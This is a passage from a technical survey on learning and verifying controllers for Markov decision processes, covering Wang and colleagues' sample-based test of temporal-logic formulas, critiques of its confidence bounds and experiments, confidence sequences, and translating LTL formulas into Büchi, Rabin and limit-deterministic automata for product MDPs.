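A formula with one probability operator and a time bound is the easiest kind to learn. Wang and colleagues test such formulas directly from samples. Their learner keeps a lower and an upper confidence bound on the highest satisfaction probability any policy attains. It collects samples until one bound crosses the formula's threshold, then answers "true" or "false". They leave nested probability operators to earlier techniques.

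### One step

Suppose a robot must reach the goal in its next step with probability greater than $p$. Let $Q_1(s,a)$ be the probability that action $a$ leads from state $s$ to the goal. The learner must find out whether $\max_a Q_1(s,a)>p$. This is a bandit problem, in which a player repeatedly chooses among options with unknown payoffs and sees only the result of the option chosen.

After $N(s,a)$ tries of an action, the learner estimates $Q_1(s,a)$ by the fraction of tries that succeeded. Hoeffding's inequality gives the estimate a margin of error,

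$$r(s,a)=\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2N(s,a)}}.$$

If the number of tries is fixed in advance, the estimate is within this margin of the true value with probability at least $1-\delta$. The lower and upper bounds are the estimate minus and plus the margin, cut off at 0 and 1. An untried action has bounds 0 and 1.

The learner always tries the action with the highest upper bound. This action is either good or little explored, so another try is useful either way. The learner returns "true" once some action has a lower bound above $p$, and "false" once every upper bound is below $p$. Wang and colleagues state that the answer is correct with probability at least $1-|A|\delta$.

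Consider an example in which two actions have success probabilities 0.6 and 0.3, the threshold is 0.5, $\delta=0.05$, and the sample means equal the true values. The better action's lower bound passes 0.5 at the 185th try, when its margin falls below 0.1. Its upper bound is then just under 0.7. The worse action's upper bound is about 0.71 after 11 tries and 0.69 after 12, so the learner doesn't try it again after the twelfth. The learner therefore needs 197 tries in total, compared with 370 for a learner that tries both actions equally often.

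### Several steps

For a formula $a_1\,\mathsf{U}^{\le T}a_2$, the labels already settle some states. The probability is 1 where $a_2$ holds and 0 where neither $a_1$ nor $a_2$ holds. Call the other states undecided, and let $V_h(s)$ be the highest probability of satisfying the formula from $s$ within $h$ steps. If the transition probabilities were available, value iteration would compute $V_h$ exactly. The learner instead uses the observed frequencies $\hat P(s,a,s')=N(s,a,s')/N(s,a)$ and carries two bounds backwards from the last step:

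$$\underline Q_{h+1}(s,a)=\max\Big\{0,\ \sum_{s'}\hat P(s,a,s')\,\underline V_h(s')-r_{h+1}(s,a)\Big\},$$

$$\overline Q_{h+1}(s,a)=\min\Big\{1,\ \sum_{s'}\hat P(s,a,s')\,\overline V_h(s')+r_{h+1}(s,a)\Big\}.$$

Here $\underline V_h(s)$ and $\overline V_h(s)$ are the largest lower and upper bounds over the actions in $s$, and $r_h$ is Hoeffding's margin with an error allowance $\delta_h$ in place of $\delta$. Both recursions start from 1 in the states where $a_2$ holds and from 0 in all others. In the published paper, the second formula mistakenly has a maximum instead of the minimum and lower values instead of the upper ones. As printed, the upper bound is never below 1, so the learner could never return "false".

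The margins work because $V_h(s')$, the true value of the next state, is a random number between 0 and 1 with mean $Q_{h+1}(s,a)$, so Hoeffding's inequality applies to its average over the samples. The learner does not know $V_h$, but both bounds stay valid if it uses a smaller number in the lower bound and a larger one in the upper bound. There is one margin for each undecided state, action and number of remaining steps, and any of them can fail, so Wang and colleagues bound the total error by $n|A|\sum_h\delta_h$, where $n$ is the number of undecided states.

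In each iteration, for every undecided state $s$ and every $h$ from 1 to $T$, the learner takes the action with the highest $\overline Q_h(s,a)$ and observes one successor. It then updates all the bounds. It answers "true" if $\underline V_T(s_0)>p$, answers "false" if $\overline V_T(s_0)<p$, and otherwise continues.

Margins add up along a run, so this test can require many samples. In the short/long example, with a horizon of ten and a threshold of 0.8, the lower bound for "long" is about 0.9 minus ten margins. If the learner has sampled each of the ten steps equally often, each margin must be below 0.01. Dividing a total error of 0.05 among ten undecided states, two actions and ten horizons gives $\delta_h=0.00025$, so each step needs about 45,000 samples, or 450,000 altogether. Running "long" from start to finish about 185 times, or 1,850 steps, could confirm that it beats 0.8.

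Nine of the ten steps have only one possible successor, but the recursion still subtracts a margin for each, and these margins account for nearly all of the samples required. If the possible transitions are known, the learner can drop them, and about 450 samples of the last step are then enough.

The method gives a yes-or-no answer, but a designer usually wants a controller as well. The natural choice is to take the action with the highest lower bound at each step, but with more than one step, the resulting policy needs its own test on fresh runs. A "true" answer then shows only that some policy beats the threshold, and the margins cover the values of the best policy, which may differ from those of the policy chosen this way.

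### Formulas without a time bound

As $h$ grows, $V_h(s_0)$ rises towards the probability of satisfying the unbounded formula $a_1\,\mathsf{U}\,a_2$, so a lower bound above $p$ at any horizon is enough to answer "true". (The paper prints "false" here, which is right for the formula "less than $p$" in its experiments but not for the formula "greater than $p$" that the algorithm is supposed to check.) A low value at a finite horizon does not show that the unbounded probability is low, because later steps may still raise it.

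Wang and colleagues therefore test the formula and its negation at the same time. A run violates $a_1\,\mathsf{U}\,a_2$ exactly when $a_2$ stays false either forever or up to and including the first moment $a_1$ is false. The highest probability of satisfying the formula is below $p$ exactly when every policy violates it with probability above $1-p$. To test the negation, the learner looks for a lower bound on the smallest probability, over all policies, of entering, within the current horizon, a state where violation is certain. This probability also rises with the horizon, so the learner can answer "false" once the lower bound exceeds $1-p$.

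The horizon starts at 1 and grows by one whenever, in every state, the action with the highest upper bound also has the highest lower bound. This action may not be the best one if the intervals overlap, although Wang and colleagues infer that it is whenever the true values lie within their bounds. For example, if one action has bounds of 0.3 and 0.8 and another has 0.2 and 0.7, the first may have a true value of 0.4 and the second 0.6. The horizon can therefore grow before the best action is clear, but this does not by itself cause a wrong answer, because the answer depends only on the bounds. The final horizon is not known in advance, so the error allowances shrink geometrically, as $\delta_h=(1-\lambda)\lambda^{h-1}\delta$ for some $\lambda$ between 0 and 1, and their sum never exceeds $\delta$.

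To find the states where violation is certain, the learner needs the graph of the MDP, which records the possible transitions without their probabilities. Wang and colleagues give a rule for the case where one policy has to keep a proposition true. They count every end component where the proposition holds in all its states, because a policy can stay there. This rule is wrong for the negation test, which concerns every policy. In the two rooms A and B, for example, the robot can cross back and forth forever, or leave B and reach the goal with probability 0.5. The rooms form an end component without a goal, so a learner using the rule would treat failure as certain there. With a threshold of 0.4, it would answer "false" although the robot can reach the goal with probability 0.5.

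Counting only the states from which no path leads to the goal removes the wrong answer, but the test may then never end. With a threshold of 0.7, the correct answer for the two rooms is "false", and the lower bound for reaching the goal should stay below 0.7. In the other test, a robot that always crosses never enters the trap, so the lower bound on certain failure stays at 0. Wang and colleagues' theorem that the algorithm stops with probability 1 does not hold here. Merging the two rooms into one state with the single action "leave" solves the problem. Kueffner, Meggendorfer and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Sequences for Online Statistical Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes*, merge end components this way before sampling.

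### The experiments

Wang and colleagues tested both algorithms on ten random MDPs with 3 to 40 states and on nine versions of a program that simulates rolling two fair dice, with 36 to 1,369 states. They computed the true probabilities with PRISM, a standard model checker. For each model, they tested the formula "the highest probability is less than $p$" with one threshold below the true value and one above. They repeated each test 100 times on the random MDPs and 10 times on the dice models, with $\delta$ set to 5%.

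The table shows the average number of iterations for some of the models. The formula is false at a low threshold, so the learner has to refute it, and true at a high threshold, so the learner has to prove it.

| Model | Horizon | True highest probability | Iterations to refute (threshold) | Iterations to prove (threshold) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random, 3 states | 4 | 0.353 | 209 (0.25) | 3,529 (0.45) |
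| Random, 40 states | 10 | 0.167 | 390 (0.08) | 30,949 (0.26) |
| Dice, 36 states | 5 | 0.375 | 16 (0.27) | 40 (0.47) |
| Dice, 1,369 states | 10 | 0.133 | 24 (0.06) | 155 (0.23) |
| Random, 25 states | unbounded | 0.191 | 1,619 (0.09) | 154,622 (0.29) |
| Dice, 1,369 states | unbounded | 0.471 | 1,995 (0.37) | 1,469 (0.57) |

All 4,360 runs of the two algorithms gave the correct answer. An actual error rate of 5% would have produced about 218 wrong answers, so the bounds were clearly conservative on these models. But every threshold was between about 0.05 and 0.11 from the true probability, so the experiments did not test what happens when the two are close.

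On the 40-state MDP, the published sampling rule draws up to 400 samples per iteration, one for each undecided state at each of the ten horizons. The 30,949 iterations may therefore have used as many as 12 million samples. They took about 35 minutes, while the refutation's 390 iterations took 27 seconds.

The iteration counts for the dice are lower than the published rules seem to allow. In the smallest model, an average of 15.6 iterations with a horizon of 5 gives at most 78 samples of any action. Even with $\delta_h=0.05$, the margin in the first state alone is then at least 0.15, but the true probability is only 0.105 above the threshold. The program may have drawn several samples at a time, although the paper describes single draws. Either way, these counts are not a safe guide to the number of samples.

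### Why proving a bound on every policy costs more

The learner can refute "every policy stays below $p$" with a single policy that reaches $p$, but to prove it, the learner must push the upper bound of every promising alternative below $p$ in every relevant state. For bounded formulas, proving took 2 to 95 times as many iterations as refuting, and the ratio was highest on random MDPs with five actions. The pattern is less regular for unbounded formulas because the learner tests the formula and its negation together.

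The one-step case has an exact theory. Kaufmann, Koolen and Garivier (2018), in *Sequential Test for the Lowest Mean*, study how many samples it takes to decide whether the smallest of several means is below a threshold. Swapping successes and failures turns this into the question about the largest. Let $q_a$ be the success probability of action $a$, let $q^*$ be the highest of these, and let $d(x,y)=x\ln\frac{x}{y}+(1-x)\ln\frac{1-x}{1-y}$ measure how easily samples tell probability $x$ from probability $y$. For a small permitted error $\delta$, the expected number of samples is at least about $\ln(1/\delta)$ times

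$$\frac{1}{d(q^*,p)}\ \text{ if } q^*>p, \qquad\qquad \sum_a\frac{1}{d(q_a,p)}\ \text{ if } q^*<p.$$

Confirming one good action adds a single term to the total, while ruling out all the actions adds one term for each. Ruling out ten equally bad actions therefore gives a total ten times as large as ruling out one.

Wang and colleagues describe their sampling rule, which tries the action with the highest upper bound, as a provably best solution of the bandit problem. Kaufmann and colleagues prove that the mirror image of this rule is optimal as the permitted error shrinks, but only when no action passes the threshold. When a good action exists, the rule samples the others too often. Suppose ten actions all succeed with probability 0.6 and the threshold is 0.5. A learner that stuck to one action could stop after 185 tries. The rule tries all ten in turn, because their upper bounds stay about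 equal, and stops after about 1,840.

Kaufmann and colleagues propose a different rule, Murphy Sampling, that is optimal in both cases. It keeps a probability distribution over the unknown success probabilities. In the mirrored version, each round draws a set of values from this distribution, on the condition that at least one action passes the threshold, and tries the action that is best in the draw. If there is a good action, nearly all tries eventually go to it. They prove this for one-step problems, but the several-step recursion would need its own proof.

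### What "model-free" means here

The method works from transition counts, so it is model-free in name only. It also keeps bounds for every number of remaining steps. It saves memory for the formulas it covers by not building a product with an automaton, but a plain "until" formula hardly needs an automaton, because the labels already show whether a run has succeeded, failed or is still undecided.

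The experiments also assume strong access to the system. In every iteration the learner draws a successor from each undecided state, as if the robot could be placed in any cell. A simulator may allow this, but a real robot usually has to travel to a state before it can act there. Kueffner and colleagues call such access the strongest of the usual assumptions and work with runs that start in the initial state. Wang and colleagues also allow sampling from complete runs, provided the relevant actions keep occurring in every undecided state. Hard-to-reach states would then delay the whole test. The learner in the experiments also knew the graph of each MDP. Unbounded formulas require this knowledge or a substitute such as the minimum transition probability, but bounded formulas do not.

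Wang and colleagues argue that estimating the whole model first is often inefficient because many transitions are irrelevant to the formula. They expect their method to need fewer samples than three earlier ones when the actions differ a lot in satisfaction probability, and the same number when all actions are equally good. They ran no experiment against those methods. Concentrating on promising actions is what saves samples, and a model-based learner can do this too. For example, Kueffner and colleagues' program estimates transition probabilities and follows the actions that currently have the highest value.

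### Stopping when the data look decisive

Hoeffding's inequality applies when the number of tries is fixed in advance, but how often the learner tries an action depends on earlier results. *Best-Arm Identification in Correlated Multi-Armed Bandits* (2021) notes that Hoeffding bounds do not cover such random counts. When the learner stops also depends on the results, because it checks its bounds after every iteration and stops as soon as they are decisive.

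The correctness proof considers the iteration in which the algorithm stops and assumes that the bounds hold there with their usual probability. This assumption is unjustified because an unlucky streak of samples that makes a bound wrong can also make the algorithm stop. Kueffner and colleagues find the same mistake in six earlier papers on estimating MDPs from samples. They do not discuss Wang and colleagues' algorithm, but their objection also applies to it.

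A case with one action shows that the theorem is false, not only its proof. If the threshold is 0.5 and the action succeeds with probability exactly 0.5, the law of the iterated logarithm implies that the sample mean will eventually leave any margin proportional to $1/\sqrt N$, however wide. The algorithm therefore stops with probability 1, and by symmetry it returns "true" half of the time. Wang and colleagues exclude this case by assuming that the true probability differs from the threshold. If the success probability is instead slightly below 0.5, the correct answer is "false". But if the difference is small enough, the samples have almost the same distribution as before for as long as the algorithm is likely to run, so it still returns "true" with probability close to one half, whatever the value of $\delta$.

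The failure matters much less when the threshold is far from the true value. A wrong answer then requires the sample mean to be off by more than the gap plus the margin, which is likely only during the first few tries, when the margins are wide. Hoeffding's inequality is also loose enough to prevent many such errors. Kueffner and colleagues looked for a case in which existing programs with Hoeffding bounds fail reliably and found none, though they note that an earlier analysis established failures for the tighter Clopper–Pearson intervals. The 4,360 correct answers are therefore unsurprising, but the stated 5% is not guaranteed when the gap is unknown.

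### Bounds that hold at every sample count

The fix is to use bounds that hold at all sample counts simultaneously. A fixed-sample interval $I_N$ contains the true value with probability at least $1-\delta$ for each $N$ separately, whereas the intervals in a confidence sequence contain it for all $N$ at once with probability at least $1-\delta$. *Confidence Horizons* (2026) describes the difference as moving "for all $N$" inside the probability statement. With a confidence sequence, one can therefore stop sampling at any time. *Time-uniform, nonparametric, nonasymptotic confidence sequences* (2018) shows that the guarantee holds even at a time chosen in hindsight.

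The simplest way to build one is to divide the permitted error among the sample counts. Since $\sum_N 1/N^2=\pi^2/6$, giving the $N$-th count an allowance of $6\delta/(\pi^2N^2)$ uses up exactly $\delta$. Hoeffding's margin becomes

$$r=\sqrt{\frac{1}{2N}\,\ln\frac{\pi^2N^2}{3\delta}}.$$

In the example with success probabilities 0.6 and 0.3, the learner now needs 889 tries of the better action and 36 of the worse, 925 in total. With the invalid margin, it needed 197.

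Much of the increase comes from giving every count its own share of the allowed error. The learner can instead update an action's bounds only when its count reaches a power of two, and give the $i$-th update the allowance $6\delta/(\pi^2i^2)$. It then stops after 512 tries of the better action and 32 of the worse. It may have to wait for the next update, but it divides the error among far fewer updates. How fast the allowances shrink also matters. Kueffner and colleagues prove that the interval never shrinks to a point if the allowance halves at each update and the updates are evenly spaced.

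Other constructions have margins that shrink at the best possible rate, in proportion to $\sqrt{\ln\ln N/N}$. *lil' UCB* (2013) gives such a bound for choosing among bandit options. Its constants are large, though, and even with well-chosen parameters the better action in the example would need roughly 900 tries. *lil'HDoC* (2024) uses the same kind of bound to find options whose mean exceeds a threshold, which is the one-step problem in another form. In its analysis, most of the extra tries needed for a smaller permitted error $\delta$ go to the good options that the learner has to certify. The number of tries for each other option grows only with $\ln\ln(1/\delta)$.

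The same change repairs the several-step algorithm. Replacing $\delta_h$ by $6\delta_h/(\pi^2N(s,a)^2)$ in each margin makes all the bounds hold in all iterations with probability at least $1-n|A|\sum_h\delta_h$. When they hold, the answer is correct whenever the algorithm stops. The margins still shrink to zero.

Kueffner and colleagues replace the separate margins for each horizon with a set of transition distributions for each state and action, containing those that the samples have not ruled out. The lower bound is the lowest average value over that set. With the promised probability, the set contains the true distribution at all times, so the bound holds for any values of the successor states, and the learner does not have to divide the error among the horizons. The policy with the highest lower bounds now also has a guarantee, because the bound holds for that policy's values as well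 as the best ones.

Their experiments indicate how much the choice of bounds affects the number of samples needed. They compared 20 methods on benchmark models with reachability requirements and no time bound, scoring each by how many times more samples it needed, on average, than the best method for the model. Their own test on whole distributions scored 1.3, Hoeffding bounds with the $1/N^2$ allowances scored 3.3, and their new version of a sound method from 2019 scored 50. The last two both rest on Hoeffding's inequality, so much of the difference must come from how a method uses its error allowance and chooses its samples.

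Tighter bounds would also help with the steps that involve no chance. Wang and colleagues suggest Bernstein bounds, which shrink faster when the results vary little, but they believe these give only asymptotic guarantees. Kueffner and colleagues use a version that is valid for finite samples. In the chain of the short/long example, where nine steps always have the same result, the margins of those steps would shrink roughly in proportion to $1/N$ instead of $1/\sqrt N$. Kueffner and colleagues did not run Wang and colleagues' algorithm or test any formula with a time bound, so it is still unknown how many extra samples a valid guarantee would need on the random MDPs and the dice.

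## Translating an LTL formula into an automaton and a product MDP

A policy for an LTL formula may need memory, as in the earlier example of the corridor with the charger and the loading bay. *Semantically Labelled Automata for Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning with LTL Instructions* (Abate, De Giacomo and colleagues, 2026) considers a robot that must visit a red zone at least once and eventually stay in a yellow zone forever, written $\mathsf{F}\,\mathit{red}\wedge\mathsf{F}\,\mathsf{G}\,\mathit{yellow}$. From the same spot, the robot should head for the red zone if it has not been there yet and for the yellow zone if it has.

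A policy that used the whole history would be hard to learn, because the learner would rarely see the same long history twice. A short summary of the history is enough, and a finite automaton can compute it. The automaton reads the labels of the run one at a time, and each label moves it to its next state. For the robot in the corridor, two automaton states suffice, "charger next" and "bay next". In the middle of the corridor, the robot turns towards the charger in the first state and towards the bay in the second.

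### Büchi and Rabin acceptance

The automaton must also determine which infinite runs satisfy the formula. An infinite run has no last state, so acceptance depends on what keeps happening. A Büchi automaton has a set $B$ of accepting states and accepts a run if it visits $B$ infinitely often. Some authors mark transitions as accepting instead, which can reduce the number of states. The corridor automaton needs only two states if its accepting transition goes from "bay next" to "charger next". Marking the state "charger next" as accepting would not work, because if the robot never went to the charger, the automaton would stay in that state forever and accept the run.

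An automaton is deterministic if its current state and the next label determine its next state. Deterministic Büchi automata cannot express some LTL formulas, and the standard example is $\mathsf{F}\,\mathsf{G}\,a$. Suppose a deterministic Büchi automaton did express $\mathsf{F}\,\mathsf{G}\,a$. On a run where $a$ always holds, it must reach an accepting state after finitely many steps. If $a$ then fails for one step and holds forever afterwards, the run still satisfies the formula, so the automaton must reach an accepting state again. Repeating this forever produces a run that the automaton accepts even though $a$ fails infinitely often.

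A Rabin automaton avoids the problem by using a list of pairs of state sets $(F_i, I_i)$. It accepts a run that, for at least one pair, visits $F_i$ only finitely often and $I_i$ infinitely often. For $\mathsf{F}\,\mathsf{G}\,a$, two states that record whether $a$ held at the last step are enough, with the "no" state in $F_1$ and the "yes" state in $I_1$. Every LTL formula has a deterministic Rabin automaton, although Hahn and colleagues note in their 2018 paper that no fixed number of pairs is enough for all requirements of this kind. The drawback for learning is that a Rabin condition does not convert naturally into a reward, whereas a Büchi condition does, as Abate and colleagues point out.

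### Guesses that depend on the future

A nondeterministic Büchi automaton with a single accepting set $B$ can express any LTL formula. A state may have several next states for the same label, and the automaton accepts a run if at least one sequence of choices visits $B$ infinitely often. Under this definition, the choices can depend on the whole infinite run, but a controller has to make them during the run.

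*Good-for-MDPs Automata for Probabilistic Analysis and Reinforcement Learning* (Hahn, Perez and colleagues, 2019) gives an extreme example, an automaton that accepts every sequence of $a$'s and $b$'s but must predict each letter before reading it. If fair coin flips produce the letters, the probability of getting the first $n$ predictions right is $2^{-n}$, so the probability of an accepting run is 0, even though the requirement holds with probability 1.

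A limit-deterministic Büchi automaton (LDBA) allows much less guessing. Its states are divided into an initial part and an accepting part, which contains all the accepting states. In the version that Bozkurt and colleagues use, both parts are deterministic, and the only choice is when and where to jump from the initial part to the accepting part. The jump is an ε-move, which changes the automaton's state without reading a label, and it can't be reversed. For $\mathsf{F}\,\mathsf{G}\,a$, the automaton stays in its initial state until it jumps. The jump is a guess that $a$ will hold from then on, and if $a$ ever fails afterward, the automaton enters a trap state.

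Even an LDBA that makes only one nondeterministic choice may have to make it too early. Suppose it must jump at the start, either to a state that accepts if the second label is $a$ or to one that accepts if it is $b$. For every run, one of the two jumps leads to acceptance, but if a coin flip decides the second label, whichever jump is chosen is right only half of the time.

The usual constructions avoid this by allowing the jump to be delayed. In *One Theorem to Rule Them All* (Esparza, Křetínský and Sickert, 2018), the jump is a guess about which parts of the formula will hold infinitely often and which will hold from then on, and the automaton can make it arbitrarily late. Under a fixed finite-memory policy, a run in a finite MDP eventually settles in a BSCC with probability 1, and everything that can happen there then happens infinitely often. A controller that waits until this point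 can guess correctly without knowing the future.

The general condition is that the automaton be good for MDPs. For every finite MDP,

$$\max_{\pi^\times}\Pr(\text{the automaton's run is accepting})\;=\;\max_{\pi}\Pr\nolimits_\pi(s_0\models\varphi),$$

where $\pi^\times$ chooses both the actions and the automaton's moves, and $\pi$ chooses only the actions. The left side can never be larger, because the automaton accepts only runs that satisfy the formula. *A Hierarchy of Nondeterminism* (2022) describes the left side as a game against nature, in which the automaton's choices must not cost the player any chance of winning. According to Hahn and colleagues, deterministic automata meet the condition, as do LDBAs with a few extra restrictions and "good-for-games" automata, whose choices never need the future even against an opponent.

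### Building the product

The product MDP runs the system and the automaton side by side. For an MDP with transition function $P$ and labelling $L$, and an LDBA with states $Q$, initial state $q_0$ and transition function $\delta$, Bozkurt and colleagues build it as follows:

1. The states are the pairs $\langle s,q\rangle$ of a system state and an automaton state, and the initial state is $\langle s_0,q_0\rangle$.
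2. An ordinary action $a$ moves the system from $s$ to $s'$ with the usual probability $P(s,a,s')$. The automaton reads the label of $s$ and moves to $q'=\delta(q,L(s))$.
3. For every ε-move from $q$ to $q'$, there is an extra action $\varepsilon_{q'}$. It leads from $\langle s,q\rangle$ to $\langle s,q'\rangle$ with probability 1, so the system stays where it is and only the automaton changes state.
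4. A pair is accepting if its automaton state is in $B$.

Written $P^\times$, the transition function of the product is therefore

$$P^\times\big(\langle s,q\rangle,\,a,\,\langle s',\delta(q,L(s))\rangle\big)=P(s,a,s')\quad\text{for an ordinary action } a,$$

$$P^\times\big(\langle s,q\rangle,\,\varepsilon_{q'},\,\langle s,q'\rangle\big)=1\quad\text{for an ε-move from } q \text{ to } q',$$

and every other transition has probability 0.

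A learner can work in the product without knowing $P$, because it observes the system's state and label and computes the automaton's next state itself. The LTL formula becomes the single requirement $\mathsf{G}\,\mathsf{F}\,B$ on the pairs, and a reward can be attached to the accepting pairs. *Reinforcement Learning for Temporal Logic Control Synthesis with Probabilistic Satisfaction Guarantees* (Hasanbeig, Kantaros and colleagues, 2019) also allows random labels, for example when an obstacle is in a cell only some of the time. Its product states therefore have a third component, the label just observed.

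### Eventually always *a*, or eventually always *b*

Bozkurt and colleagues illustrate the product with the formula $\mathsf{F}\,\mathsf{G}\,a\vee\mathsf{F}\,\mathsf{G}\,b$. The LDBA starts in $q_0$ and can stay there whatever label it reads. The move $\varepsilon_1$ takes it to $q_1$, where it stays as long as it reads $a$, and $\varepsilon_2$ takes it to $q_2$, where it stays as long as it reads $b$. From either state, any other label sends it to a trap. The accepting states are $q_1$ and $q_2$.

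The system has a state $s_0$ with the label $a$ and a state $s_1$ with the label $b$. To keep the example simple, suppose that action α stays in $s_0$, that action β leads from $s_0$ to $s_1$, and that the system can never leave $s_1$. Every run then satisfies the formula, but many runs of the product are not accepting:

| Choices from $\langle s_0,q_0\rangle$ | Labels of the run | Accepting? |
|---|---|---|
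| $\varepsilon_1$, then α forever | $a,a,a,\dots$ | yes |
| β, then $\varepsilon_2$, then stay in $s_1$ | $a,b,b,\dots$ | yes |
| $\varepsilon_2$, then β | $a,b,b,\dots$ | no |
| $\varepsilon_1$, then β | $a,b,b,\dots$ | no |
| α forever, with no ε-action | $a,a,a,\dots$ | no |

In the third row, the controller guesses "always $b$ from now on" one step too early. The system is still in $s_0$, so the next label is $a$ and the automaton enters the trap. It stays there even though the system moves to $s_1$ and every later label is $b$. In the last row, the controller never guesses, so the automaton never leaves $q_0$.

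Neither the learner nor the finished controller can undo a wrong guess during a run. In training, however, the automaton starts in $q_0$ again on the next run, and the learner can choose differently. Over many runs, it can learn that $\varepsilon_2$ has no value in $s_0$ and a high value in $s_1$. The early guess in the third row does not harm the system itself, but after a wrong guess no reward is left to guide the policy, and in a larger MDP its later actions could violate the formula.

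### From the best product policy to the best policy for the formula

Bozkurt and colleagues take the guarantee from an earlier proof and state it as a lemma. If a memoryless policy on the product maximises the probability of visiting accepting pairs infinitely often, it gives a finite-memory policy on the original MDP that maximises the probability of satisfying the formula. The memory is the automaton's current state. At each step, the controller looks up the policy's choice for the current pair. If the choice is an ε-action, the controller changes the automaton's state and looks up the choice for the new pair. Otherwise, it carries out the action and updates the automaton from the label.

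The lemma follows from two facts. First, because the automaton is good for MDPs, the best probability of satisfying the Büchi condition on the product equals the best probability of satisfying the formula. Second, a Büchi condition on a finite MDP never requires memory beyond the current pair. The best policy first maximises the probability of reaching an end component that contains an accepting pair, then stays inside and keeps returning to that pair, and it can do both with one fixed action per pair.

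The lemma concerns only the best policy, but for any policy on the product, the probability of an accepting run is a lower bound on the probability of satisfying the formula. The latter can be higher, as it is for the premature guesses in the table.

### Several accepting sets

A generalised Büchi automaton has several accepting sets and accepts a run that visits each set infinitely often. *Reinforcement Learning of Control Policy for Linear Temporal Logic Specifications* (Oura, Sakakibara and Ushio, 2020) uses the example $\mathsf{G}\,\mathsf{F}\,a\wedge\mathsf{G}\,\mathsf{F}\,b\wedge\mathsf{G}\,\neg c$. If acceptance is defined on transitions, this formula needs only two states, a working state and a trap for runs that read $c$. One accepting set contains the transitions that read $a$, and the other contains those that read $b$.

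The automaton is smaller because it stores less history. For the corridor, it has a single working state, so the product has only one copy of the middle cell. A deterministic memoryless policy therefore always turns the same way there, as it did without an automaton. A policy that chooses its direction at random in the middle cell would visit both ends infinitely often, but Q-learning normally returns a deterministic policy.

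The standard remedy is to convert the automaton into one that has a single accepting set and checks for visits to the original sets in a fixed order. If a robot passes the charger when the bay is next in the order, the visit doesn't count, and Oura and colleagues warn that the resulting reward is sparse. They instead add a vector to the automaton's state, with one bit for each accepting set. A bit changes from 0 to 1 when the run visits its set, and the vector resets to all zeros once every bit is 1. The learner can then find a good order by itself. With $n$ sets there are $2^n-1$ possible vectors, compared with $n$ stages for a fixed order, so ten sets could multiply the number of states by 1,023 instead of 10.

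Hasanbeig and colleagues also use several sets. Their reward depends on a list of the sets the run still has to visit, but the list is not part of the product state. Oura and colleagues object that the learner therefore lacks information about which sets it has already visited. The corridor example shows that a policy can need this information to work.

### How large the automaton becomes

For a formula of length $n$, Esparza and colleagues construct a nondeterministic Büchi automaton with $2^{O(n)}$ states, but their LDBA and their deterministic Rabin automaton can each have $2^{2^{O(n)}}$ states. For LDBAs, no construction can improve on this bound in the worst case. Hahn and colleagues prove that constructing other good-for-MDPs Büchi automata also takes doubly exponential time in the worst case, since a faster method would contradict the known difficulty of checking an MDP against an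 LTL formula. *New Translations From LTL with Past to LDBA and DPA* (2026) gives the same doubly exponential bound for deterministic parity automata, which also cover all of LTL, and the bound holds even when formulas can refer to earlier steps.

The bound is lower for LTL\GU, a fragment of the logic in which no "until" occurs inside an "always". Hasanbeig and colleagues report that LDBAs for this fragment are only exponential in size. "Eventually" has to count as a separate operator here, because otherwise the fragment would exclude $\mathsf{G}\,\mathsf{F}\,\mathit{charger}$. The formula $\mathsf{G}(\mathit{waiting}\ \mathsf{U}\ \mathit{served})$ is outside the fragment. Hasanbeig and colleagues describe LDBAs as much more succinct than Rabin automata in general, but also say that the two are nearly the same size outside the fragment.

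Typical automata are far smaller than the worst case. Hahn and colleagues generated 1,000 random formulas with four atomic propositions each and translated them with Spot, a general-purpose tool. Of these, 315 gave deterministic Büchi automata. For another 115, they proved that Spot's nondeterministic automaton was already good for MDPs. These automata had about 15 states on average, compared with about 46 for the LDBAs that Owl, a specialised tool, produced from the same formulas. A few large cases account for the difference in averages, and Spot's automaton was smaller for only 24% of the formulas. For the remaining 570 formulas, the check failed or ran out of time, so a user would still need a special construction.

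### Building only the states that a run reaches

The learner needs only the automaton's current state and a way to compute the next one, so it does not have to construct the whole automaton in advance. Hasanbeig and colleagues build their product MDP this way, adding pairs of MDP and automaton states as the run reaches them.

Newer translations make this easier because each automaton state carries a formula that describes what the run still has to do. The translation that Abate and colleagues use starts with the full formula and rewrites it after each label. For $\mathsf{F}\,\mathit{red}\wedge\mathsf{F}\,\mathsf{G}\,\mathit{yellow}$, a visit to red leaves $\mathsf{F}\,\mathsf{G}\,\mathit{yellow}$. An ε-action then replaces that formula with $\mathsf{G}\,\mathit{yellow}$, the guess that the robot will stay in yellow from now on. If the next label is not yellow, the formula becomes false and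 the guess has failed.

A requirement such as $\mathsf{G}\,\mathsf{F}\,\mathit{red}$ stays the same however often the robot visits red, so the remaining formula alone does not record those visits. The translation therefore keeps a second formula, here $\mathsf{F}\,\mathit{red}$. Each time this formula becomes true, the automaton signals acceptance and resets it.

The double exponential comes from the number of different formulas that rewriting can produce. Every remaining formula joins the original temporal subformulas with "and" and "or". Esparza and colleagues bound the number of logically different combinations by $2^{2^n}$ for $n$ subformulas. The bound is 65,536 for four subformulas and about 4.3 billion for five, but a single run passes through very few of these combinations.

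Abate and colleagues measured how few automaton states their program built in a simulation of a robot that moves among coloured zones. They trained one policy for many formulas and then gave it new formulas. The table compares the average number of states built with the average size of the full automaton.

| Task | States in the full LDBA | States built |
|---|---|---|
| Simple finite tasks from earlier work | 9 | 3.4 |
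| Reach a goal while obeying eight "if this, then that" rules | 107 | 3.0 |
| Complete one of eight four-zone routes, always avoiding one zone | 1,162 | 6.7 |
| Simple infinite tasks from earlier work | 4 | 3.6 |
| Visit five zones in order and finally stay in another | 34 | 7.3 |
| Obey five such rules forever | 38 | 7.0 |

The policy succeeded in 79% of runs on the 1,162-state automata. The counts in the last column are averages over runs of a trained policy, and a learner that explores for thousands of runs will reach more states. An earlier program, DeepLTL, constructs the full automaton and lists all its accepting paths before it acts. It handled one group of tasks whose automata had 83 states on average, but it failed to choose any action within 600 seconds for the rules in the last row, whose automata had only 38 on average. Listing the paths is therefore a greater obstacle than the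 number of states.

Because the automaton's states are labelled with formulas, one policy can also handle automata it was not trained on. The policy receives numerical features of the current formula, such as the share of truth assignments to its temporal parts that make it true. This share is 1/4 for $\mathsf{F}\,\mathit{red}\wedge\mathsf{F}\,\mathsf{G}\,\mathit{yellow}$ and 1/2 for $\mathsf{F}\,\mathsf{G}\,\mathit{yellow}$, so it rises when the robot reaches red. But the share can be misleading, since it is also 1/4 for $\mathsf{F}\,\mathit{red}\wedge\mathsf{G}\,\neg\mathit{red}$, which no run satisfies.

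### Smaller automata can be harder to learn with

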